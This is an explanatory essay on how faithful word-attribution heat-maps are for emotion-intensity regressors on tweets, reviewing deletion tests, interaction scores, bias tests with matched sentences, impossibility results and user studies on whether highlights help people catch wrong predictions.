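When the researchers removed only pieces of the image, the deletion scores were worse for wrong answers with all eight methods on all three benchmarks. When they also removed words from the question, the scores were slightly better for wrong answers in 21 of the 24 combinations of method and benchmark. They also ran the test in reverse, starting with everything removed and restoring the top-ranked parts first. With image and question together, the scores were better for wrong answers in 22 of the 24 combinations.

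So wrong outputs don't always have less faithful maps, and whether they do can depend on which part of the input one removes. Perhaps the models relied less on the image when they got a question wrong, which would leave less for an image map to show. The right and wrong answers also came from different questions, and the questions the models got wrong were probably harder. Yuan and colleagues report no results for words alone.

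Little of this applies to scoring emotion in tweets. A wrong answer in the study is a whole chain of reasoning with a wrong conclusion, and much of the reasoning may be sound, whereas an emotion score is a single number that can be wrong by any amount. The study is a good reason not to assume that heat-maps of bad predictions are unfaithful, but it can't show that they are faithful.

A direct test on tweets would be easy to run but also easy to get wrong. When a model greatly underestimates a tweet's intensity, its prediction tends to be near the middle of the scale, where the words have moved the score less. Suppose an additive model with a base value of 0.50 gives one tweet 0.90 because a single word adds 0.40. It gives "The possibilities terrify me" 0.56, with +0.08 for "terrify" and −0.02 for "possibilities". Deleting the top word lowers the scores by 0.40 and 0.08. Comprehensiveness,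 which measures this drop, is therefore five times as large for the first tweet, although both maps are exactly right about the model.

A better test compares each word's attribution with the change in score from deleting that word, since the error between them is zero for both of these tweets. The tester could take 300 held-out tweets with small residuals and 300 with residuals too large to be annotation noise, and match the two groups by predicted score and length. Matching is needed because a tweet whose words hardly move the score can have only a small error in either direction. For tweets of 20 words, the test takes 12,600 predictions, about as many as two and a half LIME maps.

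## When do highlighted words give a wrong idea of the model?

A heat-map can pass a deletion test and still mislead people, because they conclude more from it than the test checks. Even if every colour is correct, someone who sees "#angry" in red may wrongly assume that the hashtag would raise the score of any tweet, that the model took the rest of the sentence into account, and that the pale names in it made no difference.

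### Words that change each other's effect

Even people give the same word different weight in different tweets. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez compared annotators' scores for 1,030 tweets with and without their final emotion hashtag. Without the hashtag, the intensity score fell in 78.6 per cent of the pairs and rose in 17.8 per cent, and the mean dropped from 0.58 to 0.47.

When a hashtag was removed, the scores that fell dropped by 0.17 on average, and those that rose increased by 0.08. Two annotators changing their picks from "least" to "most" would be enough to produce a rise of 0.08, so some of the rises are probably noise. A few rises were larger. "Can't believe how rude your cashier was" scored 0.48 for fear, but only 0.31 with "#terrible" at the end. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez suggest that a speaker who openly judges a situation seems less afraid of it. They also found that a hashtag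 often had little effect when the rest of the tweet made the emotion clear, and much more when it didn't.

A good regressor has to learn such dependencies, but as with "not happy", one number per word can't show them. Here is an invented anger regressor that treats "furious" and "#angry" as partly redundant:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| blank | 0.40 |
| furious | 0.75 |
| #angry | 0.70 |
| furious #angry | 0.80 |

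The Shapley values for the last text are +0.225 for "furious" and +0.175 for "#angry". But deleting "#angry" lowers the score by only 0.05, while adding it to a blank text raises the score by 0.30.

An interaction score for the pair fills the gap. It measures how far the joint effect of two words differs from the sum of their separate effects:

pair score = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither).

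Here it is 0.80 − 0.75 − 0.70 + 0.40 = −0.25. A negative score means that the words together add less than they would separately, and a positive score means that they add more. In a longer text, the result depends on which other words are present. The Shapley interaction index averages over them:

pair score of i and j = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ f(S, i, j) − f(S, i) − f(S, j) + f(S) ],

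where S runs over all sets of the other n − 2 words. To get numbers that add up to the prediction minus the base value, one can subtract half of each of a word's pair scores from its Shapley value. "Furious" then has +0.35 of its own, "#angry" has +0.30, and the pair has −0.25, which adds up to +0.40.

A version that needs fewer predictions deletes each word of the pair separately and then both together, leaving the other words in place. For a 20-word tweet, this takes 211 predictions to score all 190 pairs, or 40 to score only the pairs that include the top-ranked word. A line under the map can list the few largest pair scores.

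Pair scores still miss effects that need three or more words, as in "not exactly thrilled". A phrase score measures the effect of removing a whole group of words at once, but someone has to choose where the group begins and ends. Deleting "furious #angry" lowers the model's score by 0.40, while deleting the words one at a time lowers it by only 0.10 and 0.05.

Checking how much a word's effect varies between similar texts also helps. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor who uses a heart disease model. The SHAP values for age rise from younger to older patients, so the doctor may conclude that a patient's predicted risk would rise with age. But when the researchers increased the age of one patient in their data and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. Changing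 the age can also change the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, which a plot of the values for age doesn't show.

They propose a card to accompany the SHAP values. They take the 50 most similar patients, vary each one's age, and plot the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the two curves are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the SHAP values to predict the effect of age. A card for "furious" could similarly show the largest and smallest changes in the predicted intensity from deleting the word in 50 similar tweets.

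Günther and colleagues also prove that if each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own input, a sum of single-input effects approximates the model well in that region. If the other inputs contribute a variance of at most ε to each of the d SHAP values, the mean squared error of the sum is at most d²ε. This guarantee is weak for text. In a 20-word text where the other words cause each SHAP value to vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, the typical error could be as large as 0.20, though it may be much smaller.

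### The right words in any order

A heat-map may highlight the same words a person would choose even though the model ignores how those words fit together. The clearest evidence comes from automatic essay scorers, which also predict a number from text. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) applied integrated gradients to two neural networks, SkipFlow and MANN. SkipFlow's developers designed it to capture an essay's coherence, while MANN compares each essay with stored examples for every grade. They used about 13,000 high-school essays on eight topics, with an all-zero input as the baseline because an empty essay should score zero.

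In the first test, the researchers deleted the words with the smallest attributions. These are the results for one topic, a story about patience scored from 0 to 30:

| Words deleted | SkipFlow: essays that lost points | Average loss, % of scale | MANN: essays that lost points | Average loss, % of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 1 | 32% | 1 |
| 60% | 63% | 7 | 95% | 8 |
| 80% | 83% | 22 | 95% | 15 |

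The average score losses cover only the essays whose scores fell. Across the experiments, SkipFlow needed on average about 31 per cent of an essay's words to come within one point of its original score, and MANN needed about 51 per cent. In one case, the top 40 per cent of an essay's words alone scored 21 with SkipFlow and 18 with MANN, compared with 20 and 18 for the full essay.

Parekh and colleagues then shuffled the sentences, which changed the scores by 10 per cent for SkipFlow and 2 per cent for MANN. Shuffling all the words changed them by about 7 and 1 per cent. The attributions hardly changed either. The researchers call this "word-soup" scoring.

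The maps gave accurate information about the models. An earlier study had found that deleting about a fifth of the words at random lowered MANN's scores by 20 per cent, whereas deleting the same share chosen by attribution lowered them by less than 1 per cent, so the attributions did identify words that MANN didn't need. SkipFlow's maps also showed one fault directly, since they had almost no colour after the first 30 per cent of an essay. But the maps couldn't show that word order hardly mattered to the models, because a model that depends on word order could produce the same colours.

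The maps also could not show whether the models understood the content. When the researchers put a false statement such as "the world is flat" at the start of an essay, about 70 per cent of the statement's words ranked in the top fifth by attribution. In one example, SkipFlow's score rose from 24 to 25 and MANN's stayed at 18.

These networks are older than today's large language models, which may use word order much better. The test is still easy to run on any emotion regressor, but random shuffling isn't ideal for tweets, because a shuffled angry tweet may still seem angry to a person. Reordering the words to change the meaning works better. For example, "I'm not angry, just tired" and "I'm angry, not just tired" contain the same words, and a regressor that gives them the same anger score fails to distinguish them, even if its heat-maps look sensible.

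The SeerNet system, which came third in the 2017 competition on emotion intensity, made several errors of this kind. It mostly added up dictionary entries for the words in a tweet and averaged their word vectors, and both steps discard word order. *Seernet at EmoInt-2017* lists some of its worst predictions:

| Tweet | Emotion | True score | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a joke with "laughs louder" and "shaking my head" | fear | 0.083 | 0.494 |
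| someone "crying with laughter" | joy | 0.847 | 0.373 |
| a complaint to a phone company, with "dammit" and "lol" | anger | 0.792 | 0.406 |
| a relapse into depression, described as "superb" | sadness | 0.917 | 0.462 |

According to the report, the first error comes from "louder" and "shaking", which the dictionaries link to fear, and the third comes from sarcasm. "Superb" is surely sarcastic too. A heat-map of the third tweet might well show "dammit" raising the anger score and "lol" lowering it, which would look reasonable to anyone who didn't know the true score. People can tell from the surrounding words that "lol" is bitter here. To test whether a model also picks up on this context, one can add "lol" to a set of friendly tweets and a set of furious ones and compare the changes in score.

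### Names that move the score a little

Small effects can be easy to miss on a heat-map. In "my daughter feels devastated", the map will colour "devastated" deeply and may leave "daughter" almost white. Even if the map prints the numbers, it is hard to tell from it whether the model treats daughters and sons differently. If "daughter" has an attribution of +0.02 against a padding baseline, "son" might have +0.02 or −0.01.

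Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested this with matched sentences. They made 8,640 sentences by filling eleven templates, such as "I made [person] feel [emotion]", with names, family members and emotion words. All the teams in a 2018 competition had to run their systems on these sentences without knowing what the sentences were for. Of the 219 systems, 183 predicted the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness, and the other 36 predicted how positive a tweet was.

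For gender, the researchers compared 1,584 pairs of scores per system. Most pairs came from sentences that differed only in words such as "my daughter" and "my son", and the rest were average scores for sentences with female and male first names. For race, they compared the average scores for 20 names common among African Americans and 20 common among European Americans, in 144 sentence frames. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant after a strict correction for the 438 tests.

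| | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 46 | 46 | 45 | 46 |
| Higher for women | 21 | 12 | 25 | 18 |
| Higher for men | 13 | 23 | 8 | 16 |
| No significant gender difference | 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Higher for African American names | 28 | 29 | 7 | 35 |
| Higher for European American names | 7 | 12 | 30 | 5 |
| No significant race difference | 11 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Of the intensity systems, 74 per cent consistently scored one gender higher and 84 per cent consistently scored one group of names higher. The average differences were at most 0.03 for gender, in systems where that difference was significant, and mostly around 0.01 or less for race. The largest difference for a single pair was 0.34, from changing one word.

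A system can be sensitive to gender without showing a significant overall difference. On anger, the 12 systems without a significant difference had average differences of about 0.04 in each direction, roughly twice as large as in the systems with a consistent bias towards women. These differences cancelled out over many sentences. Most of the 12 systems also predicted the intensity of real tweets poorly.

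The cause is harder to establish. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple baseline that learned only from the words in the training tweets. It gave higher anger, fear and sadness scores to sentences with European American names, while most systems did the opposite. The bias in those systems therefore probably came at least partly from other resources, such as word vectors trained on large collections of text. These systems date from 2018, so a current model needs its own test.

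Replacing "daughter" with "son" and comparing the model's scores gives information that is hard to get from a single heat-map. It compares the two words directly, instead of comparing "daughter" with padding. It also includes indirect effects, such as when both nouns get zero but "devastated" raises the score more in a sentence about a daughter. Repeating the replacement in hundreds of sentences can show whether a difference of 0.02 is consistent or due to chance. To show a comparison as a heat-map, one can use the "son" sentence as the baseline. Shapley values then assign the whole difference in score to "daughter", the only word that changed.

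### Words that correct other words

A word can receive a large attribution even if it has no connection with the emotion. Suppose that many tweets in an anger dataset are about the television series *Mad Men*, and that these are no angrier or calmer than the others. "Mad" appears once in each angry tweet and once more whenever someone names the series, and "men" appears only in the title. If the four kinds of tweets are equally common, the data look like this:

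| Kind of tweet | Count of "mad" | Count of "men" | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm, other topic | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| angry, other topic | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| calm, about the series | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| angry, about the series | 2 | 1 | 0.70 |

The formula 0.30 + 0.40 × "mad" − 0.40 × "men" predicts every score exactly. In a calm tweet about the series *Mad Men*, the map shows "mad" at +0.40 and "men" at −0.40. The negative weight on "men" only cancels the "mad" in the title, and tweets with and without "men" have the same average true score, 0.50. A reader who sees only the map might wrongly conclude that the model associates men with calm.

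Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, and Haufe, Wilming and colleagues have studied the problem it causes for explanations. A deletion test doesn't reveal the problem, because deleting "men" from a calm tweet about the series does raise the score to 0.70, as the map implies. A word can strongly affect the model's score without indicating anything about the emotion.

A developer can check for this by comparing the average true scores of annotated tweets with and without the word. If the averages are about equal but the word's attribution is large, the word may be correcting for another word, which the developer can look for in the pairs it often appears in. Scoring "mad men" as one phrase gives zero here, which is correct for a television title.

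Removing the weight on "men" in the belief that it is a gender bias would make the model overrate every tweet about the series by 0.40. But if the weight stays, it lowers the anger score for no good reason in tweets about men that don't mention the series, and a matched-sentence test would show a real difference between "men" and "women". The best fix is to give the model the title as a single token, or to add training tweets that use "men" in other ways.

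### What an attribution cannot rule out

Sometimes the trouble lies in the question. A user who sees "furious" at +0.30 may want to know what would happen with "livid" or "annoyed" instead. Suppose that three anger regressors give these scores to one-word texts:

| | Padding | furious | livid | Attribution of "furious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.30 |
| Model 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.35 | +0.30 |
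| Model 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.10 |

When the text is a single word, completeness alone determines that word's attribution. Models 1 and 2 have the same map but respond to "livid" in opposite ways, while models 1 and 3 respond to both words in the same way but have maps of different colours.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. One is completeness. The other is linearity, which means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also has two conditions:

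- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user asks about.
- The possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which is true of ordinary ReLU networks.

Under these conditions, one can choose any behaviour of the model near the input and any attribution value, and some model will have both. A user who must decide between two behaviours, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls", therefore can't do better than guessing from the attribution alone. In their notation,

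specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If "falls" is the behaviour to detect, sensitivity is the probability of detecting it when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when it is absent. Both are worst-case values across all possible models. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

Words don't vary continuously, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that the same proof works for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, and a position in a tweet can hold thousands of words. The theorem doesn't cover changing the input back to the baseline. For example, if the user deletes the only word of a text, completeness gives the exact change in the score.

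SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both requirements in the theorem. The theorem limits what a user can conclude from their output. Sarpong and Commey read too much into this result when they summarize it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that attributions can also mislead outside the worst case. For a family of very simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could show if a small increase in an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients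 and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images. None of the datasets contained text, and a single pixel usually matters less than a word in a tweet, so these results may not hold for text.

Attributions do carry information under some conditions, which is the closest thing to a counterargument. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone left open. Even by this weak standard, gradients are uninformative if the model can be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Gradients become informative if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change, and SHAP does if there is a limit on the depth of the trees. Maps of simple models can therefore be useful, but the user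 has to know that the model is simple, which the map doesn't show. The work deals with tabular data, and few developers could state such a limit for a large text model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. For a single input, they prove that n random queries can detect a change of size ε within a distance δ with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where L is the steepest slope the model can have. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a probability of 0.92. The number grows quickly when many inputs change together, and ten inputs need roughly 20,000 queries. For a tweet, a user often has particular alternatives in mind, and each takes only one prediction. Running the model on "livid" answers the question about "livid" with certainty.

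### Maps that change when the score does not

Retraining a regressor can change its heat-map even if its predictions stay the same. Suppose "furious" and "#fuming" always appear together in the training tweets and together raise the anger score by 0.35. One training run may give +0.30 to "furious" and +0.05 to "#fuming", and the next may do the reverse. Both models fit the data equally well, and each map accurately reflects its own model.

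*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, not that the attributions add up. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on different inputs. In the example, a faithful ranking has to put "furious" first for one model and "#fuming" first for the other, while a stable ranking has to stay the same for both. A ranking can avoid this conflict only by leaving the two words tied.

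A developer can test a heat-map by training several copies of the regressor with different random seeds and printing each word's range of attributions. If two words each range from +0.05 to +0.30 across the copies, readers shouldn't rank them. If their total is +0.35 in every copy, the map can safely give them one shared colour. When the aim is to explain a particular model already in use, that model's own map is still the right one, but the developer shouldn't present it as a finding about how anger works in language.

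Rewording can have a similar effect. Parekh and colleagues replaced the top and bottom tenth of the words in each essay, ranked by attribution, with words that had similar vectors:

| | SkipFlow | MANN |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Top fifth of words: share whose attribution changed | 18.3% | 9.5% |
| Bottom fifth of words: share whose attribution changed | 27.6% | 26.0% |

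Some change is expected, because the researchers replaced half of the words in each fifth, and some replacements, such as "cleverness" for "agility", weren't true synonyms. Still, more than a quarter of the attributions in the bottom fifth changed, while the scores changed little. Shuffling had barely changed the attributions, so a map can be stable under one kind of edit but not another.

Similar inputs can also have attributions with opposite signs. In one example by Günther and colleagues, age raised the predicted risk of heart disease for some patients and lowered it for others of nearly the same age with similar values on the other inputs. Sarpong and Commey cite several studies in which attackers produced almost any map they wanted while barely changing the prediction.

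A developer can check a tweet's map by writing five paraphrases that people would score about the same and comparing their maps. If the model scores all five between 0.68 and 0.71, but the value for "still" ranges from −0.05 to +0.12, the word's colour in the original map depends on the tweet's exact wording, and the developer shouldn't base an explanation of the model on it.

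## Do heat-maps help people notice wrong predictions?

Suppose someone sees the text "still furious lol" with a heat-map and a predicted anger score of 0.70, but doesn't know that annotators scored it 0.45. The map helps if it makes this person doubt the 0.70, but does harm if the deep red "furious" makes the prediction look well founded. No published experiment appears to have tested which happens with emotion scores, but researchers have studied how people read coloured words and whether other kinds of explanation help people catch a model's mistakes.

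### How people read the colours

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed people sentences with words shaded red and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one of the words had been to the model. In the first study, 50 people hired online each rated one word in each of 150 sentences from English reviews. The shades were random, so a full stop was as likely to be dark as "amazing". If people judged only by the shade, nothing else about a word should affect its rating. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings to see what else did.

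A second study repeated the first with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. In a third study, 60 people saw real integrated gradients from a sentiment classifier. The table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect on ratings at a given shade.

| | English, random shades | German, random shades | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of ordinary heat-maps | 7,500 | 3,750 | 3,000 |
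| Length of the word | yes | yes | yes |
| Rank of its shade in the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Length of the sentence | yes | yes | no |
| How many sentences the person had already seen | yes | yes | no |
| How positive or negative the word is | yes | not tested | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes |
| Capitals, grammatical role, place in the sentence | no | yes | no |

Word length was the only factor that affected ratings in all three studies. In the first study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise. People also gave a word a lower rating if other words in the sentence were darker, so they seem to compare shades within a sentence instead of reading each one against a fixed scale.

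The shade itself still mattered by far the most. In the first study, its test statistic (F) was 729, compared with 4.4 for rank and 4.2 for word length. F measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of an effect, but the fitted curve for shade also covers by far the widest range. In the German study, words in full capitals scored 1.91 higher than lower-case words on the statistical model's internal scale, where neighbouring ratings are about 1.7 apart. Full capitals therefore raised ratings by roughly one point out of seven, though with a standard error of 0.96 the effect could be anything from almost nothing to about two points. A capital first letter added about a quarter of a point.

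The effect of positive and negative words is the most worrying one for emotion maps. In the first study, strongly emotional words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same shade, as if people were partly reporting what they themselves found important. One participant rated a red full stop only 3, explaining that they saw no reason it should matter. If a real model had relied on that full stop, the map would have revealed a fault and this reader would have dismissed it. The effect did not reappear with integrated gradients, possibly because the dark shades fell mostly on emotional words, which would make the effects of shade and emotion hard to separate.

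*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar study on Wikipedia sentences, in which 64 people saw random shades and another 36 saw shades based on SHAP values. Word length again affected ratings in both groups. With random shades, a dark word on the left made the next word look more important if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York". A dark neighbour outside the phrase made the word look less important by contrast. With SHAP values, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead, and its direction depended on the shade of the word being rated. So it would be hard to correct a map for the effect of neighbouring words with a simple rule.

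Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in their third study, in which each person saw 50 sentences in each of three displays. For the first, they used the statistical model from the English study to predict how important each word would look, then lightened words that would look too important and darkened words that would not look important enough. This removed the drift in ratings over the session, but it produced a new distortion by word length and raised ratings overall by about 0.7 points. The second remedy replaced the colours with a bar for each word, drawn in an area of the same size whatever the word's length. The bars removed the effect of word length and lowered ratings by about 0.4 points. Most of the other effects remained, including the effect of rank, which the researchers had expected the bars to reduce.

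Bars suit tweets well because tweets have few words, and the bars can point up or down for words that raise or lower the score. However, the studies used a single colour, so they don't show how people weigh a red word against a blue one. Participants also judged only what the map seemed to show about the model, not whether the model was right.

### What BERTAgent's expert check left out

The three psychologists who checked the maps of the agency model BERTAgent also judged whether the model was right, but only so that Aghababaei and colleagues could exclude the 22 texts whose agency score seemed to have the wrong sign. The experts rarely agreed on which texts these were. Of the 22, 13 were flagged by only one expert, 8 by two, and 1 by all three. They also disagreed about false highlights, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 for one pair of experts but only 0.29 and 0.30 for the other two pairs.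 If specialists reading the whole text disagree this much about whether a prediction has the right sign, an ordinary reader will probably struggle to notice that an emotion score is 0.2 too high.

Removing texts whose predicted score had the wrong sign also left other errors in the sample. If the model gave 0.3 to a text that deserved 0.8, the text stayed in and nobody recorded the error. The check therefore measures how plausible the maps look when experts have already accepted the direction of the prediction. A developer could learn more with the same effort by keeping the flagged texts, asking the experts to score agency before they see the model's score, and comparing the map ratings for good and bad predictions.

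### Apartments with too many bathrooms

The best evidence on whether seeing a model's workings helps people correct its large errors comes from experiments on apartment prices. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only its prediction. In the first three experiments, the number of inputs also varied between two and eight. The researchers chose apartments for which nearly all the predictions were the same in every version, so only the presentation differed.

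The participants first practised on ordinary apartments with feedback. Near the end of the test, they saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, and its predicted price was far too high. The researchers measured how far participants' own estimates differed from the model's prediction.

| Experiment | People | Set-up | Correction of the inflated price |
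|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | worse with visible coefficients |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten | worse with visible coefficients |
| 3 | 1,000 | own estimates before meeting the model | no reliable difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | two inputs only | worse with visible coefficients |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | a message that the apartment is unusual | no reliable difference |

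Seeing the coefficients helped people predict the model's output, at least when it had only two inputs. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely, and in three of the four experiments they corrected its worst predictions less. For a less extreme case, an apartment with two bathrooms, the first two experiments found no reliable difference in how far people moved from the model's price. People without a model estimated that apartment's price better than people with one, although having a model helped with ordinary apartments.

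The researchers suggest two causes. People busy with coefficients may overlook the odd combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess the model's output before giving their own estimate, and those who guessed it well may have stayed close to that high number. The fourth experiment dropped this step and the harm persisted, so the second cause can't be the whole explanation. The warning removed most of the difference, which is consistent with people having overlooked the rooms.

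The coefficients of a visible linear model are an exact rule that holds for every apartment, while a heat-map gives one number per word for a single text and may not be faithful to the model. The participants therefore had better information than a heat-map would have given them, and it still did not help them find errors. But a heat-map has less to read and can highlight the problem. A heat-map of the odd apartment would have shaded the number of bathrooms the deepest red, and someone might then have asked why a one-bedroom apartment had three.

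Two of the changes would be easy to try with emotion scores. Readers could write down their own score before they see the model's, as in the third experiment. Software could also warn them about unusual texts, as in the fourth, but the researchers in that experiment knew in advance which apartments were unusual. A sarcastic tweet may contain only common words, so an automatic warning could miss it.

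### Highlights beside wrong answers

Recent experiments with text give mixed results, which depend largely on what the highlights mark. In *AI Knows Best?* by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 provided a label, and in some conditions it also highlighted the effective parts of the praise or explained its reasoning in words. One label in five was wrong, and the table shows how often people answered wrongly in those cases.

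| | Tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 52% | 54% |
| Label only | 66% | 76% |
| Label and highlights | 65% | 79% |
| Label and reasoning | 75% | 80% |
| Label, highlights and reasoning | 72% | 84% |

Wrong labels misled people. Highlights did not reliably change this, and written reasoning misled people more. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy, but highlights nearly doubled the time per task, from about 6 to 11 seconds for tutors. Each person saw only four wrong labels per condition, so the study could have missed a small benefit. GPT-4 also chose the highlights itself, and they may not reflect what led to its label, whereas an attribution method at least tries to measure that.

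Highlights did help in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* by Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026). Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents, using an AI-written answer that sometimes contained errors and, if they wished, the documents themselves. They got 78.1 per cent of the questions right without highlights, 84.4 per cent when suspect sentences were marked in one colour, and 87.5 per cent when contradicted and unsupported claims had separate colours. With short explanations added, they got 86.9 per cent, although they tended to rank that display as the most useful. A developer who asks users which heat-map they like best may therefore not choose the one that helps them most.

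Unlike a heat-map, these highlights were warnings. GPT-5 had compared each sentence with the source documents and was right about 96.5 per cent of them, so the colours gave information about where the errors were. The usual attributions give none, since they stay the same whatever the true score is. In an extra round, Kamei and colleagues deliberately swapped the warnings for half of the answers. Accuracy was 78.6 per cent with swapped warnings and 90.0 per cent with correct ones. The two sets contained different questions, so the warnings may not account for all of the gap, but the gap suggests that people follow colours even when the colours are wrong.

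Even error warnings don't always change people's minds. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) compared four kinds of feedback for people deciding whether a machine translation was good enough to share. People kept a wrong decision in 25.6 per cent of cases with highlighted errors, the highest rate of the four, and in 15.3 per cent with a table of questions and answers about the translation. They switched from a right decision to a wrong one in 10.0 per cent of cases with highlights and 7.8 per cent with the table.

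Explanations in words can improve decisions without helping people find errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people used AI advice better overall when they had such explanations, because they accepted more of the correct advice. They overrode wrong advice about as often with the explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent). A test of heat-maps could hide the same pattern if it reported only average accuracy.

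In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), the vast majority of people asked about explanations for a system that detects fake reviews judged word highlighting negatively. One wanted a short note beside the highlights saying why they were relevant. A few liked highlights for quick reading.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more faithful heat-maps help people more. The researchers showed 200 people wiggly curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether one stretch held a peak or a valley. A heat-map marked that stretch, and the researchers shifted it to cover 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the right place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people correctly predicted the AI's answers 69, 62, 54 and 52 per cent of the time, respectively, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

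So faithfulness matters, but even perfect maps helped only some people, and many of the others performed close to chance. Only 14 of the 51 people with perfect maps could name the pattern the AI used. Words are more familiar than unlabelled curves, so readers of emotion maps may do better. But a reader who already knows what "furious" means may put their own reasons in place of the model's.

### A test with the true score hidden

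In a direct test, readers would see the text, the prediction and the map, but not the true score, and would estimate the residual. The apartment experiments come closest to this, since people saw a numerical prediction and gave their own estimate. For anger in tweets, the test could run as follows.

1. The researchers pick 60 held-out tweets: 20 that the model clearly overestimates, 20 that it clearly underestimates and 20 that it gets about right. They then collect new annotations for all 60, because some of the large residuals will come from chance errors in the original scores.
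2. Readers see a few example tweets with their true scores, so that they know what 0.3 or 0.8 means on this scale.
3. All readers see each tweet and its prediction. One randomly chosen group sees nothing else, a second also sees the heat-map, and a third sees a heat-map with the same colours shuffled among the words.
4. Readers estimate the annotators' score. Their estimate minus the prediction is their estimated residual, and the researchers compare it with the true one.

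For "still furious lol", the true residual is −0.25. A reader who guesses that annotators gave it 0.60 has estimated a residual of −0.10, which is off by 0.15. If the map lowers the guess to 0.50, the error falls to 0.05.

The group without a map is essential because people can judge anger from the text alone. The map has to improve on that judgement, for instance by showing that the model treated "lol" as calming when the reader can tell it is bitter. The shuffled maps show whether any benefit comes from the attributions or just from the extra time people spend reading coloured text. If readers' average errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, about 100 readers per group would be enough to detect an improvement of 0.02 in four out of five experiments.

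The researchers should report the three sets of tweets separately. If red words make a tweet seem angrier, readers will give higher estimates for every tweet with a lot of red. Those higher estimates would look like skill on the tweets that the model underestimates, but they would make readers worse at spotting the ones it overestimates.
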